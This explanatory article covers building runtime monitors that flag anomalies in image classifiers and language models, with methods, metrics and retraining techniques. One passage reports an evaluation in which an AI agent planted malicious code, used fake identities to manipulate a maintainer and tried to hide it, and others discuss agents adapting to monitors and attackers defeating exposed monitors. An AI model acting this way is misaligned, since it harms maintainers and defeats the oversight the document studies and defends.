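# Designing AI Models So That Online Monitors Can Detect Anomalies

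## What is an online monitor, and what does it mean to build one in by design?

An online monitor, also called a runtime monitor, is a component that checks an AI model while the model is in use and reports the result in time for a person or another system to act on it. Testing, by contrast, happens before release, and an audit of logs may happen weeks after the event. The monitor is meant to detect anomalies, which are inputs, internal states, outputs or actions that depart from what the designers specified the system to handle or do.

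Most monitors are bolt-on monitors, meaning that an engineer attaches a check to a finished model without changing the model. For a built-in monitor, designers shape the model's architecture, its training or the system around it to provide the signals the monitor relies on.

Monitors are needed because nobody can test a model on every input it will meet, and because there is usually no correct answer to compare its output with during use. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) contrast this with conventional software, where a monitor can often read the true state of the system and test it against a rule. When a car's vision model reports a clear road, the monitor has no independent record of the road, so it has to use indirect evidence, such as a second sensor, the laws of physics, consistency between video frames,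 or the internal workings of the network. It also has to be quick, because the car keeps moving toward any obstacle the model has missed.

### Some basics

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers the layer receives and passes the result through a simple function, such as the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. A network with L layers computes f(x) = f^L(…f^2(f^1(x))), where x is the input, and the activations at layer l are the output of f^l.

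Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its chain of thought is the text it writes to work through a task before it answers or acts. An agent is an AI model, today usually a language model, that takes actions through tools such as a browser or a command line.

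### One case, from signal to response

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft, so that the aircraft can compute its position. The model is a small object detector trained on 6,410 synthetic images. One of the paper's monitors checks whether a new picture resembles those images.

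The monitor's signal is the picture itself, from which it computes four scores: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. The team had measured the same four properties on every training image and set thresholds at the extremes, for instance at the 1% mark. If any score falls outside its thresholds, the monitor raises an alarm. The response in the experiment was to reject the picture. An aircraft in service would need a fallback, such as another instrument or the pilot.

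The same chain works for text. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitor a language model as it writes. After each step t, a second model supplies a safety score s_t, and the alarm goes off at the first step where s_t drops below a fixed threshold λ. The system can then halt the text, pass it to a stronger checker or call a person. Raising λ catches more bad outputs but also interrupts more good ones, so the team used labeled examples to find the largest λ that kept the estimated false alarm rate within a chosen limit. They also measured detection delay, the fraction of steps completed when a correct alarm goes off. On mathematics problems, their monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

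### Where a monitor can look, and for what

A monitor can use the model's inputs, activations or outputs. The brightness check above uses inputs. Dario and colleagues built another monitor that uses activations from the last layer before the output. They recorded the activations that accompanied correct detections, drew boxes around groups of them, and treated any new detection as suspect if its activations fell outside every box. An output check might look for a runway that disappears and reappears between frames.

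A language model's outputs include its answers, its actions and, if the developer keeps it, its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends checking the chain of thought for intent to misbehave, but warns that some misbehavior will go undetected. The monitor is often another AI model. AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR uses "monitorability" to mean whatever makes a system easier or harder to monitor.

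In a fixed, deterministic model, the input determines the activations completely, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A monitor with the full input and unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the activations. They are useful in practice because the model has already done the computing, and a small classifier can reuse the results.

The simplest kind of anomaly is an input outside the operating domain, the range of conditions that the designers specified. For the runway system, the domain requires, among other things, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, a roll of at most 10 degrees and clear daylight. Position sensors and simple rules can check much of this. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training data. This is slightly different from being outside the domain, because training data rarely match the specification. Only about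 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public runway dataset lay inside the domain that Dario and colleagues specified.

A model can also give a wrong answer on a familiar input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers had confused detecting wrong answers with detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one, so comparing monitors on how well they detect unfamiliar images does not identify the one that is best at detecting errors.

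Hardware and data faults include an out-of-focus lens, a noisy sensor and a corrupted file. Dario and colleagues simulated some of these by degrading their test images. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the activation monitor caught about 6% of the errors. Faults in the computing hardware can also change a prediction, but Cheng and colleagues leave those to conventional safety engineering.

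Misconduct by an agent is a different kind of anomaly because it can occur when the input is ordinary and the model is fully competent. The LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents* describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, created fake identities to influence the project's maintainer, and then tried to hide what it had done. Standard security monitoring caught it. The attempt at concealment matters for design because an agent, unlike a blurred lens, might adapt to the monitor.

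Because the anomalies differ, monitors can complement each other, but using several has a drawback. The table gives results per 100 images from Dario and colleagues' test on 2,212 ordinary images.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Likeness to training images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
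| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All of these together | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

### How to tell whether a monitor is any good

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of real anomalies that the monitor flags. With all the runway monitors running, it is 9.7 out of 20.2, or 48%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the monitor wrongly flags, here 31.1 out of the 79.8 images the model got right, or 39%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 9.7 out of 40.8, or 24%. The activation monitor alone has a lower recall, 20%, but it also has a lower false-positive rate, 8%, and a higher precision, 38%. Which setup is better depends on how harmful a missed runway is compared with a needless rejection.

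Those figures describe a monitor at one threshold. Researchers often want a single number for the underlying score, and the usual choice is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal case, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of an anomaly and S⁻ that of a normal case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weakness of AUROC is that it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could afford. Gao tested a monitor that used an agent's activations to predict whether the agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.92, which looks strong. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent did obey. (The sample is small, just under the minimum of 40 that Gao had fixed beforehand.)

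Precision has a different trap, which is that it depends on how common anomalies are. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of 10,000 requests it will flag, on average, 0.9 real anomalies and about 100 normal requests. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behavior, uses the general formula. With π for the share of cases that are anomalous, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

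precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In this example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-positive rate fell from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 normal requests.

Published precision figures can therefore greatly overstate how precise a detector will be in service. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a test set in which 87% of the agent's runs had failed. It also calculates that in service, the same kind of detector, with 63% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

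A monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm when it checks a task repeatedly. Gao notes that if a harmless task gives the monitor ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The false-positive rate per message can therefore be much lower than the rate per task, and human reviewers often have to look at the whole task.

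*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity determines the false-positive rate an operator can accept, and that recall at that rate is then the measure that matters. Some monitors can't reach an acceptable rate at any threshold that flags cases. If 3% of harmless cases receive the highest possible score, every such threshold has a false-positive rate of at least 3%.

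### Signals that nobody provided

Moving a threshold trades missed anomalies against false alarms but adds no information to the signal, so a monitor's accuracy also depends on which signal it uses. Schirmer and colleagues replaced their external checker with the probabilities that the language model already computes for each token it writes. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, the share of wrong solutions that the monitor caught fell from over 90% to around 50%.

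Control theory has an exact version of the problem. Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems* calls a system completely observable if measurements of its output over a finite time are enough to determine its entire internal state. A linear system with n state variables, which changes according to dx/dt = Ax and produces the measurement y = Cx, is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Suppose two water tanks drain at the same proportional rate k, and a single gauge shows their total. Then C is (1, 1), CA is (−k, −k), and the rank is 1 instead of the required 2, so an engineer can't work out how much water is in each tank, however long they watch the gauge. Adding a second gauge to one of the tanks fixes this. IEEE's *Observability*, an overview of the field, describes how engineers use this kind of analysis to decide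 where to put sensors.

As circuits grew, chip designers faced the same difficulty because test equipment could no longer reach the internal points. Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, described two solutions. Engineers could add test points to an existing circuit, which helped but soon used up the spare pins. They could also design a new circuit so that its memory elements link into one long chain during testing, which lets a tester read the whole internal state through one or two extra pins. IEEE's *Design for testability* calls this scan design and describes it as the most widely adopted technique of its kind. Abraham (2020), in *Design for Testability*, lists its drawbacks in chip area, pins, performance and design time.

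### Three senses of "by design"

With AI models the phrase "by design" covers at least three different things, and claims about one often do not carry over to another.

Building a monitor in by design can mean specifying it together with the system. For example, a team building a model for runway landings first writes down the permitted landing conditions, then fits sensors that can check them, and trains the model only on images that satisfy them. The model itself may be ordinary. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) uses "by design" in roughly this sense when it refers to a high detection rate.

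Building in a monitor by design can mean choosing an architecture that exposes signals. For example, a developer might prefer a language model that does its long reasoning in readable text rather than in hidden activations. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies publish independently verified figures on a related property of their models.

Building in a monitor by design can also mean retraining the model so that its signals become informative. For example, a team might fine-tune an image classifier with an extra loss term that penalizes confident answers on unfamiliar pictures, so that low confidence becomes a usable warning that a picture is unfamiliar.

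A bolt-on monitor does none of this. For example, the box monitor on the runway detector observes the model's internal values, but those values come from training the model only to detect runways.

A company that rents a model over the internet has fewer of these options. It can specify its own system carefully and choose between models, but it usually cannot alter the architecture, and it can retrain only as far as the provider allows. Retraining also differs from adding a scan chain to a chip, which takes up space and slows the chip slightly but doesn't change the chip's ordinary function. Retraining changes the weights that produce the model's answers, so the team has to recheck the model's accuracy as well as the monitor's.

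## How does a monitor added to a finished model work, and why does it miss things?

A monitor added to a finished image classifier uses numbers that the classifier already computes, usually the output scores for each class or the activations of a late layer, called features. To set up the monitor, an engineer typically runs the training images through the classifier and records these values. The monitor then compares each new input's values with that record and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

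### Thresholding the top probability

The simplest monitor needs no record at all. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z_1 to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

If the logits for plane, cat and truck are 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "plane" is about 0.94. The monitor raises an alarm when the top probability falls below a threshold, say 0.9. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* after finding that the top probability tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still compare new detectors against it.

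### Measuring distance from the training data

Other monitors measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training images. A common choice since 2018 is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use as their standard example. With h for the new input's features, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for a matrix describing how the features usually vary, the squared distance to the nearest class is:

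d²(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix scales the distance relative to the normal spread. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 in the first feature then adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

This works best if each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. A nearest-neighbor monitor doesn't need that assumption because it measures the distance to the closest training examples, but it has to store training examples and search through them.

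### Storing on/off patterns

The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) records only whether each neuron is on or off, so a layer of 40 neurons yields a string of 40 bits. A ReLU neuron is on if its output is above zero. For each class, the monitor stores the strings of all the training images that the network classified correctly. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor raises an alarm if every stored string for that class differs from the new image's string in more than γ bits.

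The results depend heavily on γ. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of all images, and 10.7% of those were misclassified, so it caught about 69% of the errors. With γ = 2, it flagged only 0.6% of images, and 31.7% of those were misclassified, but it caught only about 16% of the errors.

Tools of this kind are still in development. *Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules for correct and incorrect answers from a network's activations, then counts how many of each a new input satisfies. It reports "correct", "incorrect" or, if the counts are tied, "uncertain".

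### Drawing boxes around each class

On/off patterns discard how strongly a neuron responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) kept the actual values and drew boxes around them, as Dario and colleagues later did for the runway detector. For each class, a box runs from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron across the correctly classified training images. The monitor accepts the network's answer only if a new image's values fall inside a box for the predicted class.

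Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training images of trucks produce values from 1 to 3 on the first and from 2 to 6 on the second. The network then labels two pictures "truck", although each shows something it was never trained on. The first picture produces the values (4, 3). Since 4 is outside the first neuron's range, the monitor catches the first anomaly. The second picture produces (2, 5), and both values are within the ranges, so the monitor misses the second anomaly.

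The box may contain a lot of empty space. If the truck images form two groups, one with features between (1, 2) and (1.5, 3) and the other between (2.5, 5) and (3, 6), two small boxes fit them better than one large box. The small boxes cover an eighth of the original area. The monitor now catches the picture at (2, 5), but it would still miss one at (2.7, 5.5) because that point is inside the second box.

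Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the features with a clustering algorithm before drawing the boxes. Retraining the network can tighten the boxes further. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) added a way to estimate how much empty space the clustering removes. They also drew boxes around the features that accompany wrong answers. The monitor labels an input "uncertain" if it falls inside both kinds of box.

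### What these monitors do well

A bolt-on monitor leaves the network's own accuracy untouched, although it may reject some correct answers.

These monitors usually need little memory or computation. A box for d neurons takes 2d stored numbers, however many training images there are. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop while checking several layers.

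An engineer can also add such a monitor to a model that nobody can retrain, as long as the supplier gives access to the features or at least the probabilities. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a separate safety team can build the monitor later. If a model and its rejection mechanism are trained together, any change to the mechanism means retraining the whole model. The survey also suggests that a separate team may be less likely to repeat the original developers' mistakes.

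Cheng and colleagues claim a further advantage for safety certification. Every alarm from their monitor is genuine in the sense that the stored patterns contain nothing similar. The network's answer may still be correct, as it was for almost 90% of the alarms in their test with γ = 0.

### How they perform now

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, updated the box method and compared it with other detectors added to finished models. Their version monitors more than one layer and replaces the yes-or-no result with a score, such as the number of intervals an input violates. It then averages the scores across classes, giving more weight to classes to which the network assigns a higher probability.

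The table shows AUROC for detectors attached to the same ResNet-50 network, which was trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The anomalies are pictures from other datasets, some similar to the training images and some clearly different.

| Detector | Similar anomalies | Clearly different anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
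| Nearest neighbors | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Updated boxes | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| SCALE, which rescales activations | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The newer methods are much better than the 2016 baseline at detecting clearly different pictures. They are only slightly better at detecting similar ones, and the basic Mahalanobis detector is barely better than chance on those.

A method that works well on one network may not work well on another. ASH, which modifies activations before computing its score, reached 0.96 on the clearly different pictures with the ResNet-50. On two transformer networks it scored 0.52 and 0.45, which is no better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues also found conflicting results across the literature and no settled guidance on which layer to monitor.

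Results at a fixed threshold better show how a monitor would perform in practice. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) built boxes from intervals that contain about 95% of each neuron's values, so that a few extreme training images could not stretch them. They set the threshold so that the monitor raised an alarm on 10% of correct answers to familiar images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the monitor caught between 15% and 39% of errors, depending on their cause, compared with 10% for random alarms at the same rate. On simpler images of German traffic signs, it caught between 39% and 97%.

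Some published scores also reflect mistakes in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose anomalies included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### Networks give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Monitors miss some anomalies partly because softmax has no option for "none of these". The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1. They also depend on the size of the logits. If an unfamiliar picture doubles the logits in the earlier example to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of "plane" rises from 0.94 to 0.997. Ordinary training rewards large gaps between logits on the training images and does nothing to keep the gaps small on other images.

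Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three types of clothing and then tested it on a fourth. The network assigned many of the unknown items a probability close to 1 for one of the three known types, just as it did for familiar items. The team had to use probability thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 to reject the unknown items, and the method still performed poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes.

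Larger networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, monitors based on the models' outputs missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images. They also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar examples, the monitors missed over 92% of examples from a dataset built from questions and answers.

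Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A familiar photograph that contains several objects may have more than one reasonable label, which lowers the top probability. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

### Training discards information that the monitor needs

Monitors that use features instead of probabilities run into a different limit, which information theory can state exactly. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let D be whether an input is anomalous, X the input, Z the features that the network computes from X, and S any score that a monitor computes from Z alone. The data-processing inequality then gives:

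I(D; S) ≤ I(D; Z) ≤ I(D; X)

Each processing step can lose information about whether the input is anomalous, but cannot add any. If a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat produce identical features, every monitor that uses only those features must treat them the same way.

Training encourages this kind of loss because it rewards only the distinctions the task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize planes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A Mahalanobis monitor detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Monitoring the output probabilities instead would not recover the difference, because the network computes them from the same features.

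To estimate how much information is missing in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with this advantage, and with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on a difficult dataset. They treat this shortfall as an error that no feature-based monitor can remove. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

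*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case in which all training images come from one domain, such as X-rays. It divides an input into class features x_y, which determine the label within that domain, and independent domain features x_d, which show that the image is an X-ray. In the proof, ideal training keeps everything needed to predict the label and discards the rest. Since every training image is an X-ray, x_d does not help predict the label, so the learned representation z contains no information about it, or I(x_d; z) = 0. The network might then distinguish two diseases well even though its representation contains no information about whether an image shows a lung or a street sign.

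Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely. Yang and colleagues tested 11 single-domain datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and playing cards, and summarized the results for ten of them. For one type of network, a top-probability monitor detected images from other domains with an AUROC of 0.87. A Mahalanobis monitor on the same network reached 0.94, so the network had kept some domain information that the first monitor did not use.

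The team then added a filter that compares images using the features of a separate, general-purpose vision model. Combined with a nearest-neighbor monitor, the filter raised the AUROC to 0.99. The filter is also added to a finished model, but it avoids the information limit because it uses the original image. It requires running a second network, and it did not help with new classes from the same domain, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.76.

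### Nobody has examples of the anomalies to come

Even a good score needs a threshold, which an engineer has to choose before knowing what will go wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this lack of knowledge matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three image datasets, two network architectures and four types of monitor, including top-probability, Mahalanobis and box monitors. Each monitor was meant to reject wrong answers and accept correct ones. They tested each one against nine threats: three sets of images from unknown classes, three kinds of image degradation such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which alter images deliberately to cause errors.

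The researchers chose each threshold using normal images, either alone or combined with one of three sets of threats: the threat used in the test, the eight others, or all nine. They then tested the monitor on separate normal images and new examples of the test threat.

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on normal images and examples of only the threat the monitor would later face. This is a problem for published evaluations that tune and test a monitor on the same kind of anomaly, because an operator rarely knows which kind to expect. Tuning on a variety of other threats did not work as well. When the tuning data included all eight other threats, adding the right one made no significant difference, because its examples were too small a share of the data.

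The measure used to set the threshold also mattered. In early trials, the researchers used F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold that rejected every image. They then tried either balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers before using F1 or replacing F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct answers accepted.

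For an operator who does not know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning the monitor on normal images alone and optimizing the geometric mean. This works without examples of threats because the network also makes mistakes on normal images, and the monitor can be tuned to detect those. The recommended approach beat the best alternative that used other threats when measured by the geometric mean, and did not differ significantly from it when measured by F1. The tests compare how the approaches rank across 216 cases, so they do not show how much recall an operator loses by not knowing the threat in advance.

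## How can a classifier be retrained so that unfamiliar inputs stand out?

A monitor cannot recover a distinction that a network's features have lost, but retraining can change which distinctions the features preserve. Engineers don't have future anomalies to train on, so they have to train for some other goal and hope that detection improves as a result. They can use only familiar inputs, for instance by packing the features of each class into a tighter cluster so that unfamiliar inputs are more likely to fall outside the clusters. They can also train on stand-in anomalies, such as assorted pictures from the web, and hope that the network will treat real anomalies the same way.

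### Packing each class more tightly

Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Into the unknown*, retrained image classifiers to make them "monitor-friendly". Their monitor clusters the training images' features as the box monitor does, but it measures how far a new input lies from a cluster's center. The distance comes from an earlier version of the work by Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), also called *Into the Unknown*:

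d(p, B) = max over i of |p_i − c_i| / r_i

Here p is the new input's features, c_i is the center of cluster B along axis i, and r_i is the cluster's radius along that axis. The distance is the largest deviation from the center on any single axis, relative to the cluster's radius on that axis. If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. It raises an alarm when the distance to the predicted class exceeds a threshold, set to 1 by default.

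A few training images that lie far from the rest can enlarge the radius so much that unfamiliar inputs fall within it, but lowering the threshold would flag those training images too. Kueffner and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by retraining the network to move those images closer to the rest.

To do so, they turn the distance into a loss. For each training image, L_distance is the distance to the nearest cluster of the image's true class. A network trained on this loss alone would forget how to classify and pack all its features together, so the team combines it with the ordinary classification loss, L_task:

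L = αβ·L_distance + (1 − α)·L_task

The factor β is the total task loss divided by the total distance loss over the training set. It puts the two losses on the same scale, which matters because an accurate network already has a very small task loss.

The weight α depends on the network's current accuracy a and a minimum accuracy a_min that the user chooses:

α = 1 − 10^(−γ), where γ = (max(a, a_min) − a_min) / (1 − a_min)

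With an accuracy floor of 90%, a network that is 100% accurate has γ = 1 and α = 0.9, so training focuses on tightening the clusters. At 95% accuracy, α is about 0.68. At 90% or below, α is zero and the network trains only on its original task. In one run on traffic signs, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 95%, which lowered α. Accuracy recovered after three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and α rose again.

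Every change to the weights moves the features, so the monitor's centers and radii go out of date during training. The team rebuilt the monitor after each epoch, since rebuilding it after every small batch of images would have taken too long. But each rebuild changes the goal. The radii come from the training images, so the outermost images return to a distance of about 1, however much the cluster has shrunk. The team therefore froze the monitor halfway through the retraining so that the network could settle. Training continued to pull features inward, leaving some of the frozen boxes empty, so the finished network needs a newly built monitor.

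### What the retraining achieved

Kueffner and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and German traffic signs. In one experiment, they compared networks trained for 16 epochs with the ordinary loss against networks switched to the combined loss after roughly the first fifth of training. They varied the number of known and unknown classes.

The monitor's accuracy improved in almost every setting, mainly because its recall rose, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement was largest when the inputs included several unknown classes, and ordinary training usually worked just as well when there was only one.

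In the other experiment, the network started with about half of the classes. The monitor sent suspicious images to a source of correct labels, which could be a person, and the network learned a new class once it had enough labeled examples. The table shows results with the same kind of monitor before and after adding the distance loss. The last column comes from the first experiment.

| Dataset | Precision of alarms | Classes learned | Effect on false-positive rate |
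|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 → 0.82 | 10 → 10 of 10 | Fell |
| Clothing | 0.74 → 0.75 | 9 → 9 of 10 | Sometimes rose, in one setting by more than recall |
| Traffic signs | 0.67 → 0.67 | 37 → 42 of 43 | Sometimes rose, but by less than recall |

Precision hardly changed. The most visible gain is that the network learned five more traffic signs, though each count is the highest a method reached, and an ordinary box monitor reached 38 without retraining. With a top-probability monitor, precision on the signs was higher, at 0.75, but the network learned only 34 of them. The retraining tests left out CIFAR-10, which the team used elsewhere in the paper, so they do not show whether the method works on pictures of everyday objects.

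### The unfamiliar input can move too

Suppose a cluster has its center at (2, 4) and radii of 1 and 2, and an image from an unknown class has the features (2.8, 4.5). Its relative deviations are 0.8/1 = 0.8 and 0.5/2 = 0.25. The distance is the larger of these, 0.8, so the monitor accepts the image. If retraining halves the radii to 0.5 and 1, the distance for the same point becomes 1.6 and the monitor flags it.

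This assumes that the unknown image's features stay where they were. Retraining may move them too, because the network processes familiar and unfamiliar images with the same weights. If the new weights halve every deviation from the center, the unknown image moves to (2.4, 4.25) and its score is 0.8 again.

The loss is computed only on familiar images, so it doesn't prevent the network from also mapping unfamiliar images close to the cluster centers. In the extreme case, a network could map every possible image exactly onto one of the centers. With a frozen monitor, its distance loss would be zero and it could still classify every familiar image correctly, but the monitor would never raise an alarm.

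In the networks that Kueffner and colleagues trained, the clusters became tighter and also moved further apart. This leaves more empty space between clusters for unfamiliar images, and the higher recall suggests that many of them landed there. However, this evidence comes from simple images, and the method does not guarantee this result.

### Giving each class a pattern in advance

A designer can decide beforehand what the activations for each class should look like, instead of tightening whatever clusters form. Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don't Know*, call their version a Total Activation Classifier. Before training, they give each class a random string of bits, its code. They also divide the neurons in several layers into groups and add up the activations in each group. The sums from all these layers form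 the input's activation profile A.

Training pushes a group's sum up if the code for the correct class has a 1 in that position, and down if it has a 0. With C_j for the j-th of L bits and σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss for one input is:

L_code = −(1/L) × the sum over j of [C_j log σ(A_j) + (1 − C_j) log(1 − σ(A_j))]

Suppose a code has only two bits, and an input produces the sums 2 and −1. The loss is about 0.22 if the correct code is (1, 0) and about 1.72 if it is (0, 1). Training on this loss alone was unstable, especially with 1,000 or more classes, so the team added a second loss that only requires the profile to be closer to the correct code than to the others.

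In use, the classifier picks the class with the nearest code, and the monitor uses the distance to that code as its score. Two random codes differ in about half of their bits, which is around 24 bits spread over three layers in a CIFAR-10 test with 48-bit codes. An input therefore has to resemble a class in many respects before its profile matches. As with tightening, though, training on familiar images doesn't stop the network from giving an unfamiliar one a profile that matches a class's code.

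The CIFAR-10 network was trained with codes from the start. The paper's main results come from a different version, a monitor added to an existing classifier. The classifier is frozen, and small added layers are trained to convert its activations into codes. On ImageNet photographs, this monitor detected the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the top probability. On a set of user requests to a digital assistant, it detected requests of an unknown type with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.970 for the largest logit, which requires no extra computation. Because the classifier itself was not retrained, these results are little evidence of whether designing a classifier around codes is worthwhile. *Model Card for Total Activation Classifier*, published by ServiceNow, the company where the method was developed, recommends training from scratch only for smaller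 models, where it is expected to give more robustness but require more computation to train.

The method also depends on keeping the monitor secret from anyone trying to fool it. Monteiro and colleagues tested images with small, deliberate alterations. When the attacker could see the classifier but not the monitor, the monitor named the right class for 54% of images under the most effective attack. When the attacker could see both, the figure was 2%. *Monitor your models with Total Activation Classifiers*, a later article by the team, also says that an attacker can defeat the method if the private monitor is exposed.

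### Keeping confidence from growing

Logit normalization targets overconfidence directly, without changing the features. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) traced part of the problem to the ordinary classification loss. Once a network classifies a training image correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by scaling up all the logits, which also raises the top probability. They found that the logits grew during training for unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

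Their remedy is to divide the logits by their overall length before computing the loss. For logits z with the correct class y, the length is ‖z‖ = √(z_1² + … + z_K²), and the loss is:

L = −log [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / the sum over k of exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖))]

The logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 0) now give the same loss, because dividing by the length turns both into (0.97, 0.24, 0). The network can reduce the loss only by changing the proportions between the logits. The constant τ must be small, or the scaled logits will be too close together for the loss to approach zero. With ten classes and τ = 1, the loss can't fall below about 0.8. The team used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10.

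The monitor then uses the top probability in the usual way. In one example, an ordinarily trained network gave a top probability of 1.0 for both a familiar and an unfamiliar picture. After training with logit normalization, the top probability was 0.66 for the familiar picture and 0.14 for the unfamiliar one.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The share of anomalies the monitor missed fell from 50% to 16% for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 80% to 58%. The results varied a lot between collections. With the CIFAR-100 networks, the share missed fell from 79% to 46% on pictures of house numbers, but only from 81% to 80% on photographs of places.

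### Training on stand-in anomalies

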